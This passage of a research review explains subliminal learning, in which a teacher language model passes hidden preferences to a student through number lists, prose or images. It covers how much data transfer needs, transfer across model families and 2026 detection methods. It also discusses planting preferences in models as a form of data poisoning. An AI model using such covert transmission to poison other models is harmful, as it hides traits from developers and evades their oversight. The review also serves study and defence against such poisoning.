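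The training method strongly affects whether a preference transfers, but "artifact" is probably too strong a word, because the effect is not confined to LoRA. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists and tuned their training settings, and their students of the 8B version named the teacher's animal almost every time. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it. One of their methods was to train only the table that converts tokens into numbers, without LoRA.

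### Why it takes so many numbers

Published demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of lists. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, found that far fewer lists contain enough information, but in a noisy form. They steered the teacher with a known vector and measured how accurately the student recovered it. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every next token recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists, but one trained only on the tokens the teacher had picked was much less accurate, even with tens of thousands.

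Suppose the teacher's preference raises the probability of a certain digit from 50% to 52%. The full probabilities show this immediately. With only the chosen digits, it takes about 2,500 examples for the difference to reach twice the typical sampling error.

The student also has to train for a long time, which makes the noise worse. Some parts of the vector hardly affect the numbers, and training recovers those last. If λ measures how strongly a part affects the numbers and η is the size of the gradient steps, then after *k* steps the student has recovered a share of

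1 − (1 − ηλ)^*k*.

Recovering 90% takes 22 steps when ηλ = 0.1 and about 2,300 when ηλ = 0.001. Over that many steps, the student also fits the chance errors in the sampled digits, and these errors distort the weakest parts most. Drawing more independent samples reduces the errors, but training longer on the same samples does not. Chen and colleagues found that new answers to the same prompts helped as much as answers to new prompts.

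Someone who publishes text for others to train on normally supplies only the chosen tokens. Number lists are therefore a far less efficient way to poison a model than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues.

### Transfer between different models

The student and teacher do not strictly need to share a base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares two students, one Qwen and one Llama, trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller experiments showed the same gap.

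*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between small models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data or their architecture. Ordinary prose seems to carry a preference across model families better than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two other 2026 studies that reached this conclusion. The teacher can express a preference indirectly in many more ways in prose than in numbers, and some of these probably have the same associations in every model.

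The preference can also show up in images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used number lists to train a student model that handles both text and images, then used the student to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the student's favourite animal more often. Preferences for a colour or a style did not carry over to the pictures in this way.

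### How this compares with learning from a classifier's errors

In Wallace's experiment, the closest one with images, a new network learned to read digits from clothing pictures labelled by a digit network. The new network learned about outlines, which people can see in the clothes and which also distinguish digits. By contrast, nobody has found anything in the number lists that relates to cats. The lists also don't contain wrong labels, because almost any number is an acceptable continuation.

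Nakkiran's non-transferring alterations are a better match in this respect, because networks with other starting weights learned almost nothing from them. Subliminal learning suggests that a student can pick up a network's quirks if both started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues showed this with small MNIST digit classifiers. When teacher and student shared starting weights, the teacher passed on what it had learned through outputs that had no meaningful connection to it.

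The distillation account explains all of these cases, since it requires only that the student imitates the teacher. Ilyas and colleagues' account, based on real features of the data, fits Wallace's result much better than it fits the number lists. The weak transfer from Qwen to Llama suggests that their account may still partly apply to the number lists, because two separately trained models can share a connection between animals and numbers only if something in their data or design produced it in both.

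### Finding a preference without knowing what it is

Filtering the text for mentions of the preference can't stop subliminal learning, and early defences required the developer to know what to look for. Several methods from 2026 don't. Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that best explains a dataset. If the teacher had the instruction *s*\*, the average loss of the unchanged model under another instruction *s* is

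*L*(*s*) = *H* + average of KL(*p*(· | *x*, *s*\*) ‖ *p*(· | *x*, *s*)),

where *H* doesn't depend on *s*. The term KL measures how far the model's predictions under *s* are from those under *s*\*, and it is zero when the two match. With enough data, the true instruction therefore gives the lowest loss.

There are too many possible instructions to try them all, so Hu and colleagues first optimise a string of numbers in place of the words. They then ask the model to put the string into words, and keep the sentences that lower the loss most. In 18 of 20 attempts with number lists, the result named the right animal. The next best method succeeded in 7 attempts, and most others in none. The search also identified the animal in datasets from which a student had failed to learn it, so a dataset that seems harmless in one training run may still affect a student trained differently. The search was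 less reliable when the researchers had steered the teacher with a vector instead of giving it an instruction.

Egan and colleagues train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, covering different tasks, and search for a direction in which the weights always change by about the same amount. Suppose three datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a hidden preference, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a useful skill. The average change is six times as large for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the preference and about 0.6 for the skill, so the preference stands out.

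In tests on seven new tasks, this method found the animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. But it always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden preference, so a person has to exaggerate the change and see how the model's answers differ. It can also fail if the preference helps with the tasks or varies a lot between datasets. Amjith and colleagues' method needs only one trained model, and it identified nearly every student's preference from the student's weights.

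These methods avoid part of the problem that Khaddaj and colleagues described for images, because they compare the data or the trained weights with a known base model. A developer who doesn't know which model wrote a text lacks that advantage. An attacker may not have planted a preference found this way, since a teacher model also passes on its accidental habits through the same numbers.
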